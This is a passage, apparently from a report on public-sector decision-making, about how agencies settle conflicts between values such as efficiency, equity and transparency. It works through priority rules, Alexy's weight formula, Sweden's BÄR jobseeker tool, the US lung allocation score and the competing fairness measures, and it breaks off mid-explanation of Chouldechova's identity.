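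### Avoiding a conflict or learning from it

Strategies also differ in how openly officials treat a conflict. *Managing Value Conflicts in Public Innovation* (Meijer and De Jong, 2019) distinguishes avoidance, coping and learning, nicknamed the ostrich, chameleon and dolphin strategies. Officials who avoid a conflict ignore or hide it. Those who cope engage with it as much as they must to move a project forward. Those who learn either revise the project in response or hold an inclusive discussion about the conflict.

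*When Innovation Causes Conflict* (de Jong, Meijer and Giles, 2021) describes two Dutch projects that illustrate different ways of handling value conflicts. In one, the Dutch Vehicle Inspection Authority proposed to digitise the signatures on driving licences as a pilot for a national electronic identity system. Some people valued its efficiency, while others worried about privacy, security or fairness to citizens without a licence. The authority first ignored the objections, hoping the critics would back off, and the project stalled. It then held long discussions with many interested groups, but by then it was too late. More than ten years later, the country still had no national electronic ID.

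The second project was an index of young people at risk, which would help agencies share information and coordinate care. The design came to allow racial profiling and data sharing with law enforcement. The team concentrated on the benefits and overlooked the privacy risks until the national data protection authority objected strongly. The team then made partial changes to the design and governance and let communities try the index, and the project went ahead. Meijer and De Jong conclude that prolonged high-level deliberation can hinder innovation, while local experiments may help people learn about value conflicts.

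Two projects in one country are weak evidence for that advice. De Jong and colleagues also measure success mainly by whether the innovation advanced, which is the innovator's standard. The partly corrected system for tracking young people went ahead, but it may still be worse for the public than no system.

Avoidance leaves no entry in a log, so a check has to test for missing entries. An agency could require a register of objections before it approves any new system. An empty register for a database on vulnerable children should be enough to block approval. Learning produces more records, and a rule can require the team to respond to each objection by either changing the design or explaining why it rejected the objection. A deadline would keep the discussion from dragging on as it did with the electronic ID.

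Escalation, in which officials pass a conflict to a higher level, also translates well into a machine-checkable rule. The rule would send any objection left unanswered for, say, 30 days to a named superior. Under such a rule, the Dutch proposal to soften the benefits law, which never reached the minister, would have shown up as overdue.

### Conflicts passed down to the front line

Politicians sometimes agree on a text because it is vague enough to satisfy everyone, which leaves the officials who carry out the policy to choose between the conflicting values. De Graaf suspects that this is becoming more common in countries with coalition governments. The political scientist Michael Lipsky studied "street-level bureaucrats" such as police officers and social workers, and thought their basic problem was how to treat people as individuals while handling large numbers of them. Officials can deal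 with conflicts that the policy left open because they have discretion, the freedom to decide a case on its circumstances. They often do so by routine, choosing once between the values and then repeating that choice.

Administrators' choices depend partly on how they see their job. Jensen and colleagues describe research on Dutch veterinary inspectors. Those who saw protecting public health as central to their role were more likely to exclude every possible health risk than to also consider economic effects. Doctors face a similar conflict with antibiotics, which may help the patient but also make bacteria more resistant. Doctors strongly oriented towards individual patients prescribed more antibiotics, while those more motivated by public service prescribed fewer broad-spectrum ones.

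A doctor in either group can defend each prescription, so checking decisions one at a time would probably find nothing wrong. But Jensen and colleagues warn that employees who redirect their efforts towards their own values may treat similar cases differently or bend the rules.

An agency can detect differences in how strictly officials decide claims if it assigns the claims at random. Suppose two officials each decide 500 claims, and one refuses 60 while the other refuses 20. Chance would very rarely produce a gap that large, so it almost certainly comes from the officials and not from the claims. The figures don't show which official is right. The stricter one may be missing cases of hardship, or the more lenient one may be ignoring a condition in the law.

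When an agency replaces these officials with software, whoever writes the rules must deal with the conflict the officials had been handling. If the minister and senior managers do not settle it, a programmer will have to, probably without knowing that the question was controversial. Before writing any code, the agency could give the same difficult files to several experienced officials and see where they disagree. Each disagreement may mean that the policy is incomplete, and someone with the authority to complete it should decide how.

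### Can a choice be rational without a common scale?

Cost–benefit analysis requires a common scale, usually money, for comparing values. Thacher and Rein argue that officials can act rationally without one. In their view, rationality is often "less algorithmic" than traditional accounts suggest. It relies on judgements about what is appropriate at a particular time and place, which officials may find hard to express as means to a stated end. If they are right, a formula derived from good decisions may leave out some of what made those decisions good.

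The same issue arises in the courts. *Incomparable values in adjudication* describes a common worry that when incomparable values conflict, reason can no longer guide judges, who can only pick one value over the other. Some theorists think legislatures and higher courts can manage the problem, and Jeremy Waldron thinks it is mostly illusory. The article argues that both views wrongly assume people can relate plural values only by ranking them. Casuistry would be one alternative, since people who disagree about which value matters more in general can still agree that a new case resembles an old one.

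Rutgers (2019), in *The Rationalities of Public Values*, thinks incommensurability matters for the foundations of public values but hardly for everyday conflicts, in which officials have to decide anyway. He also questions the claim that values about procedure are incommensurable with values about performance, because it is hard to say which values belong to which kind. Scholars usually class efficiency as a performance value, for example, but people can be efficient only in pursuing some other value. His point about everyday conflicts is less convincing, because officials who have to decide could do so without comparing the options, for instance by tossing a coin.

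A more practical objection is that these strategies can hide choices from the public. An agency that uses firewalls or cycling never has to say how much of one value it gave up for another, and Stewart noted that governments don't like to be seen taking from one group to pay another. Some strategies depend on silence, such as the "gag rules" Thacher and Rein mention, which keep a divisive subject out of public debate.

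Technical methods can hide choices just as well. During the Covid pandemic, the Dutch government justified most of its decisions by citing advice from a team of only medical experts, although the decisions also affected personal freedom and the economy. De Graaf reports evidence that the health ministry tried to influence that advice. Giving each option a numerical score would not have made the government more open if nobody outside it knew who had chosen the numbers.

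Publishing the strategy would meet part of the objection. An agency could state how it handles each known conflict, who decided that and which group is worse off as a result. It could also count how often its officials favour each value. If they chose a quick decision over a full hearing in 37 of 40 recorded conflicts, they may have had a good reason each time, but claimants have in effect been living under a rule that puts speed first. The minister should either adopt that rule openly or change it.

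## Setting a priority rule

Some conflicts remain after an agency has clarified its definitions and tested better designs. For these, the agency needs a priority rule, a stated way of choosing when values conflict. "Balance efficiency against equity" is too loose, because two officials could both follow it and choose different systems. With a checkable rule, anyone who starts from the same scores reaches the same result, which may be a shortlist rather than a single system.

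The invented benefits agency is now choosing among three systems for selecting claims to review. Its staff have scored each system from 0 to 100 on three values. How to produce such scores is a separate problem, so this example takes them as given.

| System | Efficiency | Equity | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 60 | 40 |
| Q | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| R | 65 | 65 | 55 |

The agency could apply any of five rules to these scores, and some of them demand much more than others.

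| Rule | What the agency must be able to compare | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Scores on the same value | R drops out |
| Minimum level, here 50 for transparency | Each score with a fixed level | P drops out |
| Strict order | The rank of each value | P if efficiency comes first, otherwise Q |
| Weighted sum | A point on one value with a point on another | Depends on the weights |
| Maximality | Whichever pairs of options it can rank | P and Q are both allowed |

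### Dominance

One option dominates another if it is at least as good on every value and better on at least one. Q beats R on all three values, so the agency can drop R without deciding how much any value matters. Hardly anyone would object to this rule, and a program can apply it quickly.

Ruling out an option can still be a mistake if the list of values is incomplete. If R stores much less personal data than Q, adding a column for privacy would make R worth considering again. The scores may also be too rough to support the comparison, since a five-point gap in transparency could disappear if someone else did the scoring.

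Ruling out dominated options seldom leaves only one. P is the most efficient system and the least transparent, so neither P nor Q dominates the other. Each value the agency adds to its list gives a weak option another chance to outscore a rival and avoid being ruled out.

### Minimum levels and strict orders

A minimum level suits values that the agency has no authority to trade away, such as a legal duty to give reasons. If the agency requires at least 50 for transparency, it must reject P, however efficient P is.

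The rule fails a score of 49 and passes a score of 50, although the difference may mean nothing. It also gives no credit for exceeding the minimum, so suppliers will tend to aim just above it. Several minimums together can exclude every option. For example, if the agency requires 75 for efficiency and 65 for equity, P fails on equity and the other two fail on efficiency. The rule therefore has to state what happens when no option passes, such as keeping the old system or relaxing one named minimum first.

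Under a strict order, the agency ranks the values and uses a lower one only to break ties on those above it. Philosophers call this a lexical order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter, then the second. The agency doesn't need to know how much more important the first value is, but the smallest difference in that value outweighs everything below it. With efficiency first, a system scoring 71 for efficiency and 0 for both equity and transparency would beat Q.

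Treating small differences as ties, an obvious repair, can leave the agency with no winner. Suppose three other systems have efficiency scores of 70, 74 and 78 and equity scores of 80, 70 and 60, and any efficiency gap of up to five points counts as a tie. The first system beats the second on equity, and the second beats the third the same way, but the third beats the first on efficiency because they are eight points apart. Fixing efficiency bands in advance, such as 70 to 74 and 75 to 79, is safer because it prevents such circles, but it brings back the problem of sharp boundaries.

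### Weighted sums

A weighted sum multiplies each score by the weight of its value and adds up the results:

total = (efficiency weight × efficiency) + (equity weight × equity) + (transparency weight × transparency)

The weights add up to 1. If all three are equal, Q gets 66.7, R gets 61.7 and P gets 60. To see how far the result depends on efficiency, call its weight *w* and split the rest evenly between the other two values. Then:

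- P's total is 80*w* + 100(1 − *w*)/2 = 50 + 30*w*
- Q's total is 70*w* + 130(1 − *w*)/2 = 65 + 5*w*

P overtakes Q when 25*w* is more than 15, so efficiency needs a weight above 0.6. This threshold assumes that transparency and equity split the remaining weight evenly. If transparency has no weight, P needs an efficiency weight just over 0.5, but if equity has none, P needs more than two thirds.

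The formula assumes that points on one value can always make up for points lost on another, so a system could score zero for transparency and still win. It also assumes a constant exchange rate along the whole scale, although moving from no explanation to a basic one probably matters more to a claimant than moving from a good one to an excellent one.

Weights mean little until the agency has fixed the scales. Analysts often rescale the scores so that the worst option on each value gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the agency does this and gives efficiency a weight of 0.55, Q beats P by 0.63 to 0.55. But if it deletes R and rescales, P beats Q by 0.55 to 0.45. R's presence therefore decides the winner, even though nobody was going to buy R. A supplier could exploit this by entering a second, deliberately poor bid. The agency should fix both ends of every scale before it sees the bids.

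A policy with a high total benefit can also leave one group worse off. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models what happens when regions merge their waiting lists for organs. Merging wastes fewer organs, so every region could gain. But when regions differ, a policy that maximises the total benefit often takes so many organs from regions with plenty of donors that they would have done better alone. Okada solves this by adjusting the priorities so that each region gets at least what it would have had without merging. A benefits agency could likewise combine minimum levels with weights by applying its legal minimums first, then using a weighted sum to choose among the systems that pass.

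Weights can also treat losses differently from gains. De Fine Licht and Folland (2025), in *AI in Public Decision-Making*, hold that the moral reason against causing harm is stronger than the reason to provide an equal benefit. They express this as a coefficient, which they adjusted until it gave consistent results across well-known philosophical thought experiments. If the coefficient were 1.5, a system that made 100 claimants worse off would have to make more than 150 others better off by the same amount. Thought experiments are very different from delayed benefit payments, so an agency would need to test the coefficient on its own cases.

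### When neither option is better

When options are incommensurable, there is no determinate ranking of them, not even a tie. A small improvement to one option can help distinguish incommensurability from a tie. Suppose experienced officials can't say whether option P or option Q is better overall, and the supplier then raises P's efficiency score from 80 to 81. If the two had been equally good, P would now be better. If the officials still can't say which is better, the options were not equal before.

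A weighted sum always gives an answer in such cases, but the answer is more precise than the judgement behind it. An agency can often decide without that much precision. De Fine Licht borrows a method called supervaluationism from the philosophy of vagueness. A vague word has several acceptable precise meanings, and the method rejects an option that does worse under all of them. The same method works for weights. If everyone at the agency agrees that efficiency should count for less than half, Q beats P however they divide the rest between equity and transparency, so they don't need to agree on that division before deciding.

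If the acceptable weights range from 0.4 to 0.7, this no longer works, because P ranks first at one end and Q at the other. De Fine Licht then turns to the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between optimal and maximal choices. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative. Maximality is a weaker condition, requiring only that no available alternative is better. Without agreed weights, P and Q are both maximal and neither is optimal. A program that checks for maximality can reject R, but it has to accept either P or Q.

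A series of such choices can leave an agency with a worse system than it started with. De Fine Licht cites the philosopher Chrisoula Andreou's warning about picking at random among options that nobody can rank. In the example of the three systems, the agency first replaces Q with P, which is no worse. A few years later, a new manager replaces P with R, which is less efficient but fairer and more transparent, so it is no worse than P. Each replacement passes the check, but R is worse than Q on all three values. To prevent this, the rule should compare a new system with the one in use and with every earlier option that is still available.

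### Proportionality and Alexy's weight formula

Courts in many countries use a different method, the proportionality test, when a public body restricts a right. The body must have a legitimate aim, and the measure must help to achieve it. The measure must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive one would serve the aim equally well. This step resembles dominance. Finally, the gain must be important enough to justify the restriction.

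The German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula for that last step. It compares two principles, *i* and *j*, when a measure restricts the first for the sake of the second:

W(i,j) = (Iᵢ × Wᵢ × Rᵢ) / (Iⱼ × Wⱼ × Rⱼ)

- Iᵢ is how seriously the measure interferes with principle *i*, and Iⱼ is how seriously *j* would suffer without it. Light counts as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4.
- Wᵢ and Wⱼ are the importance of the two principles in general, apart from the case.
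- Rᵢ and Rⱼ are how reliable the assumptions on each side are. Certain counts as 1, plausible as ½ and not evidently false as ¼.

If the result is above 1, principle *i* takes priority and the measure is disproportionate. If it is below 1, *j* takes priority. If it is exactly 1, there is a stalemate, and Alexy leaves the choice to the legislature.

The benefits agency could use this to assess a model whose selections nobody can explain. Its lawyers might grade the interference with claimants' right to reasons as serious and certain. They might grade the loss of detected errors without the model as only moderate, and as plausible rather than certain. If the two principles are equally important in general, the result is (4 × 1 × 1) / (2 × 1 × ½) = 4, so the right to reasons takes priority. A trial that proved the benefit would lower the result to 2, and regrading the undetected errors as serious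 would then lower it to 1.

The formula still requires comparing different values. It assumes that lawyers can place an unexplained decision and an undetected error on the same scale, and that each grade counts twice as much as the one below. With only three grades, stalemates are common. When importance and reliability are equal on both sides, three of the nine possible combinations end in one. Adding more principles to either side can also lead to counting the same injury twice if the principles overlap, as privacy and respect for the individual might.

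A program can check the arithmetic and confirm that a named lawyer gave a reason for each grade, but it can't determine whether "serious" was the right grade. Changing that grade to "moderate" halves the result. The formula is more useful for locating a disagreement between two lawyers than for settling it.

### De Fine Licht's framework and the Swedish employment service

De Fine Licht's framework combines several of these rules with a procedure for the conflicts they can't resolve. The agency first sorts its conflicts, then removes inferior options by dominance, supervaluationism and maximality, and looks for technical improvements. It settles the remaining conflicts through a fair process of deliberation and voting. This last stage draws on John Rawls's idea of pure procedural justice, in which a result is just because a fair procedure produced it and there is no independent standard for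 judging it.

The test case is a neural network that the Swedish Public Employment Service runs in a tool called BÄR. The tool sorts jobseekers into three groups: those too close to the labour market to need a programme called Prepare and Match, those suited to it, and those who need more intensive help. Caseworkers formally make the decision, but their instructions give them little freedom to depart from its recommendation.

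The network was 68% accurate, the linear model 66%, and the random baseline 57%, so the linear model achieved nine points of the network's eleven-point improvement over guessing. Neither model dominates the other, because the network is more accurate and the linear model is easier to explain. Supervaluationism doesn't rank them either, because the network is better on every reading of "accuracy" and the linear model on every reading of "legal justification".

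At the next step, de Fine Licht finds that the network appears determinately inferior once legality and democracy are considered, because two percentage points of accuracy are not enough to compensate, though he adds that the decision is not clear-cut. His conclusion may well be right, but it doesn't follow from maximality. Judging that two points are too few requires weighing accuracy against legality, which the agency was unsure how to do. A program given only the scores would have kept both models.

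The order of the steps causes another problem. The interpretable combination of models that reached 74% dominates the network on accuracy and explanation, but de Fine Licht introduces it only under technical improvements, after the elimination step. An agency that follows the framework should therefore repeat the dominance test whenever its engineers add an option, because otherwise it might convene a committee to debate a trade-off it no longer faces.

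The service had tried to explain the network's predictions with LIME, software that estimates after the fact which factors led to a prediction. LIME could give different explanations for the same prediction. It also always listed the length of unemployment first, although that factor's importance varied from case to case. The service would still have passed a check that covered only whether each jobseeker had received an explanation.

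### From a fair procedure to a checkable rule

For the conflicts that remain, de Fine Licht proposes a governance committee that includes jobseekers, caseworkers, researchers, lawyers, unions and employers. It would publish its agendas and minutes, hold public hearings, and base its arguments on reasons everyone could accept. It would help members less used to this kind of debate, and vote after deliberating. People could appeal, and an outside body would enforce the process. The service had none of these arrangements when it introduced BÄR.

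Asking the people affected can also improve the predictions. According to De Fine Licht, the Danish employment service found that jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would be out of work were the most predictive factor.

The framework requires the committee to make a decision and document its reasons, but that decision may be as narrow as "buy Q", so the committee may not end up with a rule. If a supplier offers the benefits agency a new system next year, with scores of 85, 65 and 45, the earlier vote for Q over P doesn't determine whether the agency should buy it.

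The committee could vote on the weights instead. If its five members want efficiency to count for 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.7, the median is 0.5. With the remaining weight split evenly, Q scores 67.5 and the new system 70, so the agency should switch. A transparency minimum of 50 would have excluded the new system. Either way, the committee would have set its priorities before anyone knew which supplier would benefit.

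Some of de Fine Licht's questions for the committee, such as how confident the model must be for officials to skip a human review, lead naturally to thresholds. The committee could also set a threshold for choosing between accuracy and explanation. For example, it might allow an opaque model only if it is at least five percentage points more accurate than the best interpretable model tested on the same cases. The Swedish network would not qualify, because it was six points less accurate.

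De Fine Licht might object to this, because he argues against rigid pass/fail evaluation and thinks the right priorities depend on the context. But the committee can specify which decisions a rule covers and when to review it. The committee would deliberate when it sets or revises the rule, and a program would apply the rule in between. An official who thinks the rule gives a bad result in a particular case could refer the rule back to the committee.

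A program can also check parts of the procedure, including whether the committee published its minutes, which groups attended and how long appeals took, but not whether the members listened to the jobseekers. Even a well-run committee can vote for weights that suit the majority at the expense of a small group, so the legal minimums should bind the committee as well as the officials who apply its rule.

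### The US lung allocation score

The United States has used a published weighted sum to allocate donor lungs since March 2023. The national matching system is run by the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), a federal health agency, oversees. When a lung becomes available, each suitable patient gets a score out of 100, and the highest-scoring patient's hospital gets the first offer.

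The old system was closer to a strict order. OPTN (2024) describes how the computer first sorted patients into ordered groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor hospital. A much sicker patient 251 miles away could therefore rank behind one at 249 miles. OPTN (2021) presented removing these hard boundaries as an advantage of the new score.

The lung committee decided which factors to include and how much each would count. OPTN's *Request for Feedback* describes the committee's plan to construct the weights using several methods, including revealed preference analysis, which infers the weights that would best reproduce earlier choices. These weights can be expressed as exchange rates, such as how many nautical miles offset a given increase in medical urgency. This shows people the priorities implied by their earlier choices, but the weights also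 reproduce any mistakes in those choices, so someone still has to decide which priorities to keep.

OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) sets out the original weights and the ones in force since 7 May 2026.

| Factor | Original weight (%) | Current weight (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival on the waiting list | 25 | 23.61 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
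| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Immune sensitivity to donors | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Previous living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency | 10 | 15 |

Placement efficiency favours patients whose hospitals are close to the donor hospital. The amendment raised the weight on placement efficiency by five points and cut the other weights in proportion, so each of those is now 85/90 of what it was.

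The weights are only half of the rule, because each factor also has a formula that converts facts into points. For waiting-list survival it is:

points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − days/365) − 1) / 24

Here "days" means the number of days the patient is expected to survive over the next year without a transplant. Someone expected to live through the whole year gets no points, and someone expected to live half of it gets 3.94. Most of the points go to patients likely to die within weeks. In this score, unlike the simple weighted sum for P, Q and R, the value of a day of expected survival depends on how many days the patient has left.

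The amendment raised the weight on efficiency from 10% to 15%, but it also replaced the formula for distance, so distance now matters much more than that increase suggests. Under the old formulas, a patient whose hospital was 1,000 nautical miles from the donor got about 1.25 points fewer than one at 400 miles. The difference is now 9 points. If two patients differ only in distance and urgency, and the one at 400 miles is expected to survive the year, the one at 1,000 miles now comes first only if expected to live less than about 102 days. Under the old rule, the limit was about 275 days.

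### What monitoring found for blood groups

Patients with blood type O can normally accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any type. As OPTN (2023) explains, the old system generally put patients with the donor's own blood type ahead of patients with a different but compatible type. The new score dropped that preference and gave patients extra points if their blood type made a match harder to find.

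The points were too low to make up for the change. OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type Rating* traces the problem to the computer simulations behind the policy, which had not screened out patients with incompatible blood types. The live system did screen them out, so it followed the published rule correctly. The rule was unfair because its designers had tested it in simulations where type O patients could receive lungs that they can't receive in reality. OPTN identified the fault in July 2023, four months after the launch, and a new blood-type scale took effect on 27 September. Over the next three months, lung-only transplants for type O patients rose by 11.6%.

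In October 2025 the lung committee compared the two years after the correction with the two years before the score existed. According to OPTN (2025), patients of every blood type were getting transplants at a higher rate and waiting less, and deaths on the waiting list had fallen significantly for types O and B. But type O patients had gained less than the others, so their relative disadvantage had grown.

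The new score would pass a rule that no blood group may end up worse off, because by these measures every group did better, but it would fail a rule that the gap between groups may not widen. The score contains neither rule, so the committee had to decide after the results came in which comparison mattered.

The committee also looked at simulations that varied the weight of blood type from 0% to 50%. Higher weights reduced the gap but did not remove it, and they did not increase total deaths or travel distance. With the weight left at 5%, changing the scale helped type O patients only slightly, because they already had the maximum points. One member suggested reserving type O lungs for type O patients unless another patient's score was above some level. The presenter replied that a high enough weight would have the same effect. A weighted sum can therefore work almost like a strict order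 if one weight is large enough.

### How the weights changed in 2025

Before the committee could act on blood type, it turned to allocation out of sequence, in which the organisations that recover organs skip patients on the ranked list, for example because a donor's family can't wait any longer. An HRSA representative said about 15% of lungs were allocated out of sequence in 2024. *Allocation Out of Sequence in Lung Transplant* (Halpern, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that the practice was growing and was associated with giving medically complex lungs to less urgent patients. The practice may also have hurt type O patients, who received 87% of type O donors' lungs when organisations followed the list and 78% when they did not.

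HRSA pointed out that allocation out of sequence had increased since the new score began, most of all where travel had become harder. If long lists of distant hospitals were the cause, giving short distances more weight might lead the organisations to follow the list again. The committee was doubtful, because the practice had already been declining for two months and the organisations differed widely in how often they did it. One had skipped the list for only five lungs that year, four of them because time had run out.

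The committee met on 17 November 2025 to consider three new distance scales. The simulations suggested that the least harmful one, with a weight of 15%, would shorten the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduce the number of transplant centres near the top of the list from 16 to 14. Simulated deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, though within the margin of uncertainty, and children and very short patients might get slightly fewer transplants. Twelve members voted to leave the weights alone and keep monitoring (OPTN, 2025). Nine said they would choose the 15% option if the Board insisted on a change, and three abstained.

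Three days later the Board adopted that option as an emergency measure, by 30 votes to 2. OPTN (2025) notes in its summary of the meeting that deaths in the simulations rose at weights above 15% under all three scales. The Board required public comment within six months of the measure taking effect. The measure expires after twelve months unless the Board adopts or replaces it.

The Board met only some of de Fine Licht's standards. It published the formulas and its resolution, and the expiry date forces a review. But patients had no chance to comment before the vote, and the Board overrode its expert committee without solid evidence that the new weight would solve the problem. In the comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, the lung transplant programme at the Penn Transplant Institute opposed both the change and the way the Board had made it. Several patients and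 relatives asked for the old weights back.

One committee member had asked whether OPTN could reverse the change if it harmed a group of patients within two months. An attendee replied that OPTN could withdraw or adjust the policy. But a representative of the national transplant registry warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare for a significant change to show up quickly. Patients who wait longer may also reach their transplant in much worse condition, which the death rate would not capture. A rule that restored the old weights only after a significant rise in deaths could therefore leave patients exposed to harm for a long time.

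## Choosing measures and thresholds for each value

The comparison of systems P, Q and R used given scores from 0 to 100. To give a system 70 for equity, someone must first decide what counts as evidence of equity and how much of it is enough.

### From a value to a number

In *Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2013), the philosopher of technology Ibo van de Poel described a method for this called a "values hierarchy", with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. In one of his examples, housing for laying hens, animal welfare is the value, enough living space is a norm that serves it, and a minimum floor area per hen is a requirement that a farmer can build to. Each level serves the one above it and adds detail that the level above doesn't contain.

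To check conformance, the bottom level must be split into an indicator and a threshold. In the invented benefits agency, accountability might lead to the norm that claimants can get a wrong decision corrected. The indicator could be how long the agency takes to answer an appeal, and the threshold could be six weeks for 90% of appeals.

Writing out the chain helps people see what they disagree about. Two managers who argue over six weeks or eight disagree only about the threshold, and staffing figures may settle the matter. A lawyer who complains that the same official makes the decision and hears the appeal thinks the indicator is wrong, so changing the number of weeks would not resolve the complaint. A claimants' group may reject the norm itself, because it wants the agency to get decisions right before anyone has to appeal.

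### Testing an indicator

Social scientists often measure things they can't observe directly, such as poverty or intelligence. They call these things constructs, and construct validity is how well a measure captures the intended construct. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach applied this idea to computer systems in *Measurement and Fairness* (2021) and traced many harms to a mismatch between the construct and the measure. In *The Hidden Governance in AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, Jacobs and Deirdre Mulligan explain how agencies could test for construct validity.

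Suppose the benefits agency wants to use complaints per 1,000 claims to indicate how fairly it treats people. It could ask:

- Reliability: is the figure steady when nothing important has changed? Complaints may double because a newspaper printed the address.
- Content validity: does the figure cover the whole construct? Some people give up without complaining.
- Convergent validity: does it agree with other accepted measures? The agency could re-examine random files and see whether the offices with the most mistakes also get the most complaints.
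- Discriminant validity: does it pick up something else? Complaints may depend on how well claimants write letters.
- Consequential validity: what happens once people act on it? An office whose budget depends on complaints may hide the form.

The last test covers Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target. Jacobs and Mulligan apply the tests to EVAAS, American software that scores teachers by changes in their students' test results. One teacher's score rose from 6 to 96 out of 100 within a year, which would be unlikely if the scores measured teaching reliably. Poorly funded districts systematically got lower scores, so the software was probably measuring something besides teaching. It also encouraged schools to teach to the test.

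An agency that buys an AI agent will usually see benchmark scores, which are results on a standard set of tasks. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, analysed 1,304 papers on benchmarks for such agents. They looked for realistic public-sector tasks, linked as they are in real office work, and for results that cover cost and fairness as well as accuracy. No benchmark met all the criteria. A high score may help an agency choose which products to try, but it is weak evidence that a product can handle benefit claims lawfully.

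### Efficiency, transparency and accountability

An agency can meet every indicator in this table and still miss the value.

| Value | Indicator | How the agency can miss the value |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Share of claims decided within 21 days | Officials refuse incomplete claims on day 20, and the claimants apply again |
| Efficiency | Cost per decision | Claimants have to collect documents that officials used to look up |
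| Efficiency | Errors found per 100 reviews | Reviewers look for trivial slips |
| Transparency | Share of systems in a public register | The entries are out of date |
| Transparency | Share of reviewed claimants who get reasons | Everyone gets the same paragraph |
| Transparency | Share of claimants in a sample who can explain their decision | The letter is clear but gives the wrong reason |
| Accountability | Share of decisions with a named official | The official approves whatever the model recommends |
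| Accountability | Share of appeals answered within six weeks | The answers just repeat the decision |

Pairing indicators makes some of these problems visible. If the agency also tracks how many refused claimants apply again within two months, refusals on day 20 will show up in that figure. It can also compare the named official's approvals with the time that official spent on each file.

Cost per decision should also include the cost of fixing mistakes. Suppose one system costs €1 a claim and gets 80% of claims right, while another costs €4 and gets 95% right. If fixing a mistake takes €40 of staff time, the first system costs €9 a claim in total and the second €6. For language-model agents, the running cost is the price per token (a small piece of text) multiplied by the number of tokens the task takes. Rystrøm and colleagues note that total costs can differ by orders of magnitude between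 systems, so an agency should measure them on its own tasks.

Transparency is probably the easiest value to fake. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) distinguishes between nominal and effective transparency. An agency achieves nominal transparency by publishing information, but effective transparency requires that the intended readers can understand and use it. Publishing huge amounts of data can even hide the item that matters.

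For example, in 2023 Amsterdam tested Smart Check, a model that selected welfare applications for investigation. *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, correctly lists it as out of use. But the entry still includes a claim from before the live test that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. A check that counted register entries would pass this one even though it doesn't give the test results.

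The city also told applicants about the model on the application form and let them opt out. Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, an article on legal protection against risk profiling, reports that nobody did. Trust could explain this, but applicants may equally have missed the notice or feared that opting out would look suspicious, so an agency has to ask some applicants to find out what a notice achieves. Çapkurt also found it unclear whether the city told people why the model had selected them.

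Accountability indicators are similarly ambiguous. A low number of appeals can mean that the decisions are good or that claimants don't know they can appeal. The agency can find out which by re-examining a random sample of decisions that nobody appealed. A target for how often officials overrule the model would be worse than no target, because they could meet it by overruling at random.

### Five ways to measure equity

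Equity has more competing measures than the other values, and these measures can conflict on the same records. In the invented agency, 400 of group A's 8,000 yearly claims contain errors, as do 200 of group B's 2,000. A weaker model than the one in the earlier figures catches 60% of the errors in each group and wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims in each. It therefore flags 240 claims with errors and 760 correct ones in group A, and 120 with errors and 180 correct ones in group B.

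| Measure | Calculation | Group A | Group B | What equity means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Flags ÷ all claims | 12.5% | 15% | Both groups face reviews equally often |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ correct claims | 10% | 10% | People with correct claims run the same risk |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ all claims | 9.5% | 9% | Each group bears wrong reviews in proportion to its size |
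| Precision | Right flags ÷ all flags | 24% | 40% | A flag is equally strong evidence in both groups |
| Miss rate | Missed errors ÷ all errors | 40% | 40% | Errors escape equally often |

The model's results are equal for the two groups on two measures and unequal on three. Group B does worse on selection rate, while Group A does worse on precision, because 76% of its flagged claimants have done nothing wrong, and slightly worse on false positive share.

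All five compare groups, but another approach compares a person with an imagined version of the same person. Statistics Netherlands' *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making* describes a method by a researcher named Helwegen, which requires the outcome to stay the same when a sensitive characteristic is changed, such as from a non-Western background to a Western one. Changing one field in the database isn't enough, because a different background might also have led to a different income or address. The method therefore relies on estimates of cause and effect, and people may disagree about those as much as they disagree about fairness.

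The measures also need different evidence. The agency can work out the selection rate, precision and false positive share by reviewing only the flagged claims. The false positive rate and the miss rate depend on how many unflagged claims contain errors, so officials also have to review some of those at random. In group B, 80 of the 1,700 unflagged claims contain errors. A random sample of 200 would include about nine claims with errors, but by chance it could easily include four or fifteen. Random reviews also delay payments to people whose claims were not flagged.

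Every measure except the selection rate depends on officials' judgements about which claims contain errors. Suppose officials are biased against group B and wrongly record errors in 30 of its 180 correct claims that were flagged. The agency then records 150 wrong flags among 1,770 correct claims, so the group's measured false positive rate falls from 10% to 8.5%. The officials' bias therefore makes group B appear to be treated better than group A. An independent team should recheck some files without knowing the claimant's group or the first official's finding.

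### Why the measures cannot all be equal

Better engineering might narrow these gaps, but there is a mathematical limit. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved it in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), a study of the scores American courts use to predict reoffending. Her identity links four quantities:

false positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × (1 − miss rate)

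The false positive rate follows from the base rate, the share of errors the model catches, and the model's precision. Multiplying the first two gives the right flags as a share of all claims. At 24% precision, there are 76 wrong flags for every 24 right ones, or about 3.17 for each. Multiplying the share of right flags by 3.17 gives the wrong flags as a share of all claims, and dividing that by the share of claims that are correct gives the false positive rate.

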